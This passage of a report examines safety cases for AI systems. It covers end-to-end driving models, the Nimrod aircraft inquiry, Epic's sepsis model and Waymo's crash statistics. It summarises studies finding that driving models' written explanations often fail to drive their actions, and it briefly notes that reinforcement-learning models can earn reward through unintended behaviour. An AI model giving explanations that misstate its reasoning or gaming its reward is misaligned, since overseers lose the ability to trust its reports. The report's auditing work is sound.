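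A second replacement is a run-time monitor, a separate program that watches for danger during the drive and takes over when it detects any. *Argus* (2025) describes one that prevented 64% of violations when its developers attached it to three end-to-end driving systems. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) explains how such a monitor could fit into a safety case under ISO 26262. The safety case then has to show that the monitor will detect the AI component's silent failures and bring the car to a safe state, not that the component never fails silently. For the child behind the van, this works only if the monitor can detect the child independently of the driving model, because a monitor that only checks whether the planned path is smooth would approve a smooth path through a child the model had missed.

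The third is a simpler backup system. On the product page for its DRIVE AV software, NVIDIA describes an end-to-end system that runs its vision-language-action model, Alpamayo, alongside a separate "safety-certified perception and planning stack". Engineers can assign a requirement to this separate stack, so they can again use methods like AMLAS. But SMIRK's problems also return, since a backup that can overrule the main model can brake for no reason. The safety case then has to cover the rule that decides which system is in charge.

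Few of these arguments are public yet. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that the published evidence for such systems still consists mainly of benchmark scores.

### Can the model's explanation count as evidence?

SimLingo's commentary does not reliably show why the car acted, so it is a poor substitute for the missing intermediate outputs. If the car brakes and the text mentions a pedestrian, the pedestrian may not have been the reason. The training commentaries came from the logic of the rule-based program that SimLingo imitates, so SimLingo learned to write down why that program would have braked. Its driving also barely depends on the text. Without the commentary step, the share of routes without an infraction was 65% instead of 67%, a difference that Renz and colleagues do not consider statistically significant. They suggest leaving the step out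 when the model needs to run faster.

In their June 2026 study, Priyadershi and colleagues also scored explanations in words, which met three of the 19 criteria, partly met nine and failed seven. A sentence can name a possible cause, but it does not contain the chain of cause and effect called for in ISO/PAS 8800 or measure how much the cause mattered. The researchers judged only the type of output, so better-written explanations would score no higher.

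Explanations did better as a warning signal during the drive, where they tied with causal graphs. A monitor can raise an alarm when a disturbance changes the explanation. In tests on an NVIDIA model, the explanation changed in 48% of the cases where a disturbance had moved the planned path most, so the alarm would have missed about half of them. In one of the missed cases, a change in brightness shifted the path by 32 metres as the car approached a stop signal, but the explanation stayed the same. The researchers all work for NVIDIA and did the scoring themselves, though the results are unfavourable to the company's model.

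A more direct test is to change the explanation and see whether the path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They replaced a stated decision such as "nudge left" with its opposite, left the camera images alone and measured how far the path moved. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase to allow for sensitivity to wording, then compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras. In Alpamayo-1.5, the model that responded most consistently to meaning, the largest effect was 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Two others, AutoVLA and ORION, reacted more to whether there was any text than to its content. In those models, edits that changed the meaning averaged only 3%, while deleting the text or replacing it with dots averaged 16%.

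Manalu and colleagues also compared each model's stated direction with the side where its path ended. The two matched in 187 of 202 scenes for AutoVLA but only 71 of 155 for Alpamayo-1.5, slightly worse than chance. The measure is crude, because a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend may still end up to the right. But Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths ended a median of one centimetre apart, which bends alone are unlikely to explain.

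AutoVLA's results are more useful for a safety case. Its explanations usually describe the path correctly, but changing their meaning has little effect on the path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a likely reason. Going straight from image to path is easier to learn than going through words, so a model tends to do that without using its written reasoning. An explanation can therefore correctly describe what the car will do without showing why.

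Other studies suggest the same. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, asked 13 models which objects in a scene affected the car and what would happen if they changed. The best model answered 71% correctly, and four did worse than chance. Scores on these questions did not correlate with skill at planning the matching paths, although a moderate correlation would be easy to miss with so few models. Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model decided. Extra training improved the second kind by 4% and 18% over two existing training methods, so the problem may be partly fixable. For now, a developer who wants to cite a model's explanations as evidence of what caused its driving should first have to show that changing that model's reasons changes how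 it drives.

### Models that learn from rewards

SimLingo learned from examples, but Alpamayo-1.5 was also trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives a numerical reward. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* adapts AMLAS to such training as AMLAS-RL. Because the model may control the whole vehicle, its safety requirements are largely the same as the vehicle's. The model generates its own experience, so there is no fixed data set to inspect. The developers write a training plan and an internal test plan, and an independent team writes a verification plan that the developers are not allowed to see. The developers must also record the reward formula, because a model can receive a high reward for behaving in ways nobody intended.

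The worked example is a small simulated delivery vehicle. It earns a reward for getting closer to its goal, loses 0.1 for being in an unsafe zone and loses 10 for hitting an obstacle. It must reach the goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and collide in no more than 10% of missions. These are the results:

| Test | Reached goal | Average time in unsafe zones | Collisions |
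|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' 1,000 random trials | 60.2% | 15.9 steps | 7.6% |
| Verifiers' 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.5 steps | 5.4% |
| Verifiers' 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 steps | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the random trials but failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so the researchers recommend going back to revise the plans. This shows why verifiers should deliberately test difficult conditions. With 500 trials, the margin of error on the success rate is about four percentage points, so a result of 60.8% does not establish that the true rate is above 60%. Nor does a result of 57.6% in 250 trials establish that the true rate is below 60%. The time limit seems to apply to every mission, but the table gives averages, and an average of 15.5 steps is compatible with many missions taking more than 20.

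### Modules or a single model

The main argument for a modular system, with separate parts for perception, prediction and planning, is that engineers can test each part and find out which one failed. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, defends single-model driving but has said that Tesla's earlier modular approach was "so much easier to debug", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

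He replies that engineers could not write down the judgements that driving requires, such as how much room to give a cyclist when another car is coming. He adds, in a post that qwagrox reproduces in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, that the interfaces between perception, prediction and planning are "ill-defined". SMIRK gives this some support, since a detection could count as false even when the car should brake. Its collision with the running pedestrian also shows that good results for the parts do not guarantee a safe car, so a modular system needs whole-vehicle tests as well.

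Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, accepts in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that developers cannot just add data and hope that errors disappear. He wants an architecture that learns from end to end and still supports a "behavioral safety case". Wayve and the University of Warwick have also developed a method for testing driving data sets against the operational design domain, described in *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025). The method could show that the training data include children near parked vans, but not that the model learned to brake for them.

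Some developers combine the two designs. McKinsey's *Reinventing autonomous driving in the age of generative AI* describes systems whose perception and planning modules are trained together but still produce intermediate outputs that engineers can check separately. Those outputs could at least show whether the perception module had detected the child behind the van. Engineers would still have to test whether the planner used that information.

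## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case that missed a fire hazard

SMIRK and SimLingo drive only in simulators, so a mistake in their safety cases could not kill anyone. The safety case for the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force, covered a real fleet, and an outside adviser had signed it off. On 2 September 2006, one Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. The Nimrod had no learned component, but his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), is relevant to products that have one because it describes how people wrote, checked and approved the safety case.

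### A fire in which perhaps nothing broke

XV230 had just refuelled in mid-air. Haddon-Cave thought it most likely that some of the fuel overflowed and entered a bay low in the fuselage, where it touched a duct carrying air at about 400 degrees. The bay had no fire-extinguishing system, and the crew could not reach it. The danger had built up over 20 years. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace connected an extra air-conditioning unit to it in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

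The Military Aviation Authority, a regulator set up after the inquiry, points out in its safety-case manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, that the valve that let the fuel out and the duct that ignited it may well both have worked as designed. In a car, a hazard that arises without a fault would fall under ISO 21448, and a search for faulty parts would not find it. Some doubt about the cause remains because most of the wreckage disappeared. An earlier board of inquiry considered a leaking fuel coupling equally likely.

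### Forty per cent of the hazards left open

British regulations introduced in September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, had begun the Nimrod's safety case in 2001. It carried out the first two phases, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence finished the third in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

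BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation to do more work. Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot-air duct, was in both groups. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company deliberately kept its customer from learning how many hazards remained open or unclassified, and gave the impression that it had finished the job. In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he recalled that the sign-off happened during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for "a number of failings" and apologised in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009).

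The ministry's project team did not read the reports carefully either. It then rated H73 as "tolerable", which Haddon-Cave says it plainly was not. The safety case included the fire hazard, but the people who worked on it missed how dangerous the hazard was and never identified how overflowing fuel could reach the duct.

QinetiQ should have caught this. It was a separate company advising the customer, which made it more independent than many assessors in the car industry. But it never clarified its role, and it sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting. It then signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.

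Some of the errors were plain enough for anyone who knew the aircraft to spot. The manual lists these among others:

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system detects and puts out fires in the bay | The bay had neither detection nor suppression |
| The hot-air duct is in use only while the engines start | It was routinely in use throughout the flight, for air conditioning |
| Insulation keeps the outside of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some parts |
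| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | In 1988 there were 30 such leaks in a year |

If the leak rate in the last row applies to a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would require 30 million flying hours a year, or more than 3,400 aircraft in the air day and night. It may instead apply to a single coupling, which would narrow the gap, but the manual still calls the estimate far too optimistic. Crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, could have corrected the estimate. According to Haddon-Cave, they did not help draw up the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

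### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this saw the safety case as a way of documenting what they already knew. But the 30 years were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the fleet had flown with this combination of fuel and heat for only about half that time. The permanent refuelling equipment dated from about 1989. There had also been a recent warning in November 2004, when the hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod while the safety case was still unfinished.

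Haddon-Cave's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes how budget pressure made things worse. The ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its output costs by 20% in about five years. It launched more than 900 cost-reducing initiatives, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. In 1998 an airworthiness team warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do too much with too few people and aircraft. Notes of a meeting about the team's report describe the concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". A former senior officer told the inquiry that "by 2004, you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead.

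Time was also short, and BAE Systems rushed its work and cut corners. The leaders of the project team were preoccupied with savings, reorganisation and two wars, and gave the safety case less attention than it needed. Haddon-Cave says this partly explains their failures but does not excuse them. The Nimrod's replacement was also late. Without that delay, XV230 would probably have been out of service by September 2006.

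### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. She published *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* as a working paper in 2011. Among the problems she sees, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias first, meaning the tendency to seek out evidence for a conclusion already reached. Spelled out, the objection goes like this:

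1. The author of a safety case has to argue that a system is acceptably safe, and so knows the conclusion before starting.
2. People who start from a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and pay less attention to evidence against it.
3. The finished document therefore contains mostly support. If nobody pursued a doubt, a reader sees no gap where it should have been.
4. A reviewer who works from the document comes to see the system as its authors do, and checks the argument instead of looking for ways the system could kill someone.
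5. An approved safety case therefore records the confidence of its authors and reviewer without having tested it.

Much of this fits the Nimrod. Haddon-Cave calls such safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies, and every error in the table above made the aircraft look safer than it was. But this pattern is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the errors in the manual were chosen because they helped to explain a fire.

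It is harder to judge from this case whether reviewers absorb the authors' view. QinetiQ could hardly have absorbed it from reports it had not read, and reading them would have revealed the open hazards. Much of the failure was neglect and, on Haddon-Cave's account, concealment, neither of which needs a theory of bias to explain it.

The evidence about reviewers elsewhere is mostly anecdotal. In a 2014 mailing-list thread, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's view that safety cases lead regulators to adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld, asked why the engineers who check civil aircraft don't then "suffer from it in spades". A contributor to a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew of companies that had presented the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and had seen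 no difference in how assessors approached it. This suggests that the bias, if it exists, isn't peculiar to safety cases, though assessors may still have it.

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, calls this a "bold statement". Offshore drilling would be dangerous under any system of regulation, so the comparison is weak evidence against safety cases unless it accounts for that danger. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, say some of the criticisms rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they accept that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible criticism.

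### Defeaters, counter-arguments and Assurance 2.0

The usual reply is to keep safety cases but require their authors to record their doubts. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a conclusion is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. Suppose a safety case for the Nimrod included the claim that an extinguisher would control a fire in the bay. A rebutting defeater would be that the bay has no extinguisher, and an undercutting defeater would be that nobody has checked the bay.

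GSN now has an extension that lets a reviewer add a goal challenging part of the argument, support that goal with evidence, and mark what it has defeated. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) uses this extension in a study of automatic review by language models.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter version, in which safety-case authors search for defeaters by stating counterclaims, such as "this aircraft is not safe", and building countercases for them. Where possible, each step of the main argument should be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the sub-claims are. Authors justify a step with "side claims", for example that a list of hazards is complete. The finished case also records the defeaters they have answered.

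The method also asks how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) recommends a measure that treats claim and counterclaim symmetrically. For a claim C and evidence E, one formula with this property is:

(P(E | C) − P(E | not C)) / (P(E | C) + P(E | not C))

Here P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The result lies between −1 and 1. It is zero when the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false.

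### One defeater, worked through

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that engineers claim the stop-sign reader misses fewer than one sign in 1,000, and support this with 3,000 recorded approaches without a miss. A reviewer notices that they recorded every approach in dry weather, although the claim does not exclude rain. The reviewer's observation is an undercutting defeater, because it gives a reason to doubt the claim but no evidence that the reader fails in the rain.

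The reviewer then counters that the sign reader misses one sign in 100 in the rain. The authors believe that it misses one in 10,000 in any weather. If both sides agree about dry weather, the chance of 3,000 dry approaches without a miss is 74% whoever is right. The measure is therefore zero, and another 30,000 dry approaches would not change that. A test on 600 wet approaches would help show which side is right. The chance of no misses is about 94% if the authors are right and 0.2% if the reviewer is, so a test with no misses would score 0.99.

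Suppose the engineers run the wet test and the reader misses 12 signs, or 2%. If a fifth of all approaches are in the rain, the overall miss rate is about four in 1,000 even if the reader never fails in dry weather. The doubt has become a rebutting defeater, because the result shows that the claim as written is false.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that, under Assurance 2.0, the safety case's authors must now defeat the defeater, mitigate it or openly accept it as a residual doubt. To defeat it, the engineers could retrain the reader on wet images and test it again. They would need fresh recordings, because the 600 have now influenced development, and the reader would have to process about 3,000 of them without a miss to match the dry-weather evidence. To mitigate it, they could restrict the system to dry roads, but then they would need evidence that the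 car reliably detects rain. If the doubt is significant and they can do neither, the safety case does not support its main claim.

### Evidence that the remedies work

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) cites several reports of practitioners using defeaters on real systems to counter confirmation bias. These reports show that engineers can apply the method. To show that it makes products safer, or even that it finds more errors, researchers would need a comparison. For instance, they could plant known errors in a safety case and count how many of them reviewers find with and without a countercase.

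Comparisons like that are rare in this field. NASA (2016) examined a related remedy, techniques for calculating a numerical level of confidence in a safety argument, and knew of little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. Their proponents usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment. Habli and colleagues add that no one has a good answer to whether most safety activities, not just safety cases, work. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, ran an experiment, but it tested whether the choice of notation affects the structure of an argument.

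More recent papers describe difficulties in finding and handling defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic process, the search for defeaters can itself suffer from confirmation bias and become superficial. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, by researchers from Warwick and Wayve, uses Assurance 2.0 but lists the practical handling of defeaters and bias among that approach's limitations. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) finds that engineers still describe defeaters inconsistently and that reviewers struggle to check them. The paper proposes a standard form and demonstrates it in two case studies.

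The Nimrod example also suggests that no method of recording doubts can ensure that people resolve them. Hazard H73, marked "open", was already close to a recorded defeater, but the project team dismissed it as tolerable, and nobody with the time and authority to object did so.

Haddon-Cave's recommendations were mostly about people. He still considers safety cases "invaluable", but he wanted the armed forces to write their own, with a major role for the crews and engineers who use the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", as a reminder that their purpose is to manage risk. The Military Aviation Authority now looks for evidence of independent assurance before it endorses a safety case. It lets those responsible for the aircraft choose the checker, provided commercial, peer or rank pressures do not unduly influence the checker. That condition alone would not have solved the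 problem with QinetiQ, which did not read the reports it had.

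## The Epic sepsis model: a vendor's accuracy figure tested by an outside hospital

The outside check at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital, was more thorough than QinetiQ's. Researchers with no stake in sales of the Epic sepsis model tested it themselves, using records the hospital already held.

The Epic Sepsis Model is meant to warn hospitals that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. Epic Systems sells electronic health records, and in 2021 more than half of American hospitals used its software. The company released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies facts from a patient's record by learned weights and adds them up. It produces a score from 0 to 100, recalculated every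 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic's own documents gave the model an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

### What Michigan found

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. An external validation tests a model on patients who played no part in its development. The researchers combined two definitions of sepsis. The first was the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the second required a diagnosis code for sepsis together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours. By this measure, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The model's area under the curve was 0.63.

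The hospital sent alerts at a score of 6, which was within the range Epic suggested. Scaled down to 1,000 patients with one stay each, the results look like this:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags, here 22 out of 66, or 33%. The alert burden is the work that the alerts create. Staff would have to check 181 patients to find 22 with sepsis, or about eight for each case found. A doctor learned very little from the absence of an alert, because 95% of patients without one did not have sepsis, compared with 93% of all patients.

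The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. It does not depend on the alert threshold. The example has 66 patients with sepsis and 934 without, which makes 61,644 possible pairs. At 0.63, the model ranks about 38,800 of them correctly, compared with about 51,200 at 0.83 and about 30,800 by coin toss. A hospital can't work out its alert burden from the area under the curve alone, because the burden also depends on the threshold and on how common sepsis is.

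Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the patients the model caught. It caught only 183 who had not received them in time, or about five in the example of 1,000. The model therefore raised alerts for 38 patients for each one whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

Too many alerts can also make staff stop paying attention. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. The pandemic had changed the mix of patients, and even accurate alerts are disruptive when a hospital is short of staff.

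### How both figures could be true

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap between Epic's accuracy figure and Michigan's to how each side defined sepsis and its onset.

Epic had developed the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis. Billing practices differ between hospitals and departments, and a doctor can miss a case that then never reaches the bill. Wong told MedCity News (2021) that the model was in effect trained to identify "which patients will be billed for sepsis". A later study shows how much the definition alone can matter. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a newer version of the model on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals. They kept the model and the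 patients the same and changed only the definition:

| Definition | Main purpose | Cases | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC's Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis-3, an international consensus | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1, from the Medicare agency | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |

A vendor could quote 0.94 and a critic 0.85 without either of them making a false statement.

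Timing probably mattered more. Epic had defined the onset of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team left out scores that came after an intervention. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders go into the record, and at 12:15 the model's score jumps. If the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at two o'clock, an evaluation can count that score as nearly two hours' warning, even though the doctor had acted before it rose.

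This seems to have happened often. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) summarises a second Michigan study, which covered 77,000 adults. With scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. At a single hospital, the choice of time window changed the result by more than the gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's. This is also the most damaging explanation for the gap, because a model that recognises sepsis once a doctor has begun to treat it can be accurate but useless as a warning.

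The patients differed too. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, a 2023 comparison found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. The mix of patients can have a large effect even within one hospital group. In Dutta and colleagues' study, 68% of visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Many of these people were presumably easy to rule out, and including more easy cases raises the same model's score. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the area under the curve was 0.89 for all visits but only 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department.

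### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model, as a hospital should before using it. It told Fierce Healthcare (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*) that a threshold of 6 suited a rapid-response team that "wants to cast a wide net", but that ward doctors and nurses would want a higher threshold, which produces fewer false alarms.

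A higher threshold would have reduced the number of alerts, but it would not have improved the area under the curve, which covers every possible threshold. It would also have missed more than 44 of the 66 patients with sepsis.

Epic cited the 183 patients in its own defence, saying in a statement to TechTarget that the model would probably have identified 183 people "who otherwise might have been missed". The researchers had cited the same figure as evidence that the model added little to ordinary care. An earlier alert could have been valuable for those patients, but whether it was worth checking 38 people for each of them depends on the staff's other work. Epic also pointed to researchers at University of Colorado Health, who had found the model more accurate than their existing warning score. That finding is consistent with an area under the curve of 0.63 if the older score was worse.

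Epic denied that the model was secret, because hospital administrators could see the full formula and customers could read its accuracy measurements on a company website. But only customers had this access. The researchers objected that hospitals were relying on confidential documents that no independent reviewer had examined.

### The second version

These results no longer describe the model in use at hospitals that have upgraded. Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, months before the Michigan paper appeared, and released it in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that the company also adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. Version 2 combines many small decision trees instead of using one weighted sum, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' data.

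Version 2 is clearly better than version 1. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated both on 227,091 visits at four American health systems. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 and from 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. Epic's own figures for version 2, 0.83 to 0.86, fall inside the range the researchers found. When they counted only scores from before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, version 2's area under the curve was still 0.80 to 0.90.

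Staff would still face many false alerts. When the researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients with alerts had sepsis. To find one case that began within the next 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts.

The 60% sensitivity figure also excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. Of every 1,000 patients there, about 59 had sepsis. The model had no usable score for 18 of them and caught about 25 of the other 41. If the excluded patients count as missed, sensitivity at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%. Epic disclosed the limitation, and excluding these patients is reasonable when comparing models, but a hospital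 that reads only the headline figure would expect the model to catch more cases than it does.

Another weakness, which is harder to remove, is that an alert can help create the case it appears to have predicted. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if doctors take a culture and give antibiotics, and an alert can prompt them to do both. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new model went live, which is some reassurance. The Mass General Brigham study avoided the problem by running the model for more than five months without showing clinicians the scores. Its result of 0.89 held up when the researchers used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures. It fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first order for lactic acid, another common test when doctors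 suspect sepsis.

Neither study was designed to measure whether version 2 saves lives. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests Epic's model improves outcomes. That study compared deaths before and after a hospital introduced alerts from the first version, and used billing codes to identify sepsis.

In August 2025, four years after the Michigan paper became public, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2. Epic now presents the later research as support for its approach. Its spokesperson told the reporter Anuja Vaidya in 2026 that the benefit of local validation and customisation "is consistent with guidance Epic provides customers". Local training helps, but it also means each hospital runs a slightly different model. In the four-site study, the score needed to catch 60% of cases varied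 between sites from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

### When prediction software counts as a medical device

A law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. In their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), Faruq and Deoras of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

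- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information about a patient, or with sources such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports a professional's decision with recommendations.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, and so not rely mainly on the software.

Sepsis alerts fail this test. The FDA listed sepsis prediction tools as devices in its 2022 guidance, as TechTarget reported at the time. When the agency revised the guidance in January 2026, its commissioner promised to "cut unnecessary regulation", but the law firm Covington found no fundamental deregulatory shift (*5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance*, 2026). The revised guidance still classes software as a device if it analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition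 "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a professional. One reason is that nobody has time to check the software's reasoning in an emergency, and people under time pressure tend to trust it too much. Epic's offer to show administrators the formula would not address that concern, because a nurse or doctor at the bedside has to judge the alert.

The guidance is not binding and does not name Epic's model, but its description fits the model. Some makers have obtained FDA authorisation for sepsis tools. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* reports an area under the curve of 0.81 in external validation for one of these, the Sepsis ImmunoScore. That is no higher than the figures for Epic's second version, but the patients and definitions differ, so the figures do not show which tool is better.

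### Why a hospital could check, and a car owner usually can't

The Michigan researchers did not need Epic's source code or training data because the hospital's records contained the model's scores, the patients' outcomes and the times at which doctors acted. A car buyer has no comparable records. The car's software may record what it detected and when it braked, but those logs usually go to the manufacturer, and police or insurers hold any crash reports.

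Sepsis is also common enough that one hospital can test a model in less than a year. Serious crashes are so rare that a researcher needs records from a large fleet, which usually only the operator has.

An honestly reported figure can mislead in the same ways for vehicles. A carmaker and a regulator may count different events as crashes, just as a vendor and a hospital counted different patients as septic. A fleet that drives mostly on quiet, dry roads is like a set of patients most of whom were never seriously ill. With driver assistance, the driver's role is similar to the doctor's. If the driver prevents a crash by braking before the system reacts, the trip counts in the system's favour unless the evaluator knows who braked first.

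Silent testing is less informative for a car than for a hospital. Mass General Brigham could hide the scores and wait to see who developed sepsis. A carmaker can let its software plan in the background while a person drives, then compare the software's plans with what the person did. But other road users respond to the person's driving, so the comparison cannot show whether the software's plan would have ended in a crash.

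## Waymo: crash rates as evidence of safety

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. It is one of the few operators that publish how far their cars drive, so outsiders can check some of its safety claims, much as the Michigan researchers checked Epic's. On its *Safety Impact* page, Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. It says its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

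### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a fleet's fatal crashes happen at random, at an average rate of λ per mile. The chance of having none in n miles is e^(−λn). As in the stop-sign test, 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ requires this chance to be no more than 5%:

e^(−λn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

RAND, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). At the rate it used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the American death rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. At 1.4, the fleet would need to drive about 214 million miles.

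A single death raises the required distance from 275 million to about 435 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 580 million. A fleet with a fifth of human drivers' fatality rate would still have a 45% chance of at least one death in its first 275 million miles. To show that its rate was that low, it would need to drive nearly 1.4 billion miles without a death.

Researchers can draw conclusions much sooner from more common types of crash. The first three rates below are Waymo's baselines for human drivers in its five areas, and the last is RAND's national figure.

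| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash in which an airbag opens | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

The company made the same point in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), when it had only 6.1 million miles of supervised driving to analyse. That was enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions. But a fleet with fewer minor collisions does not necessarily have fewer deaths, because its remaining crashes could be unusually dangerous.

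### The latest figures

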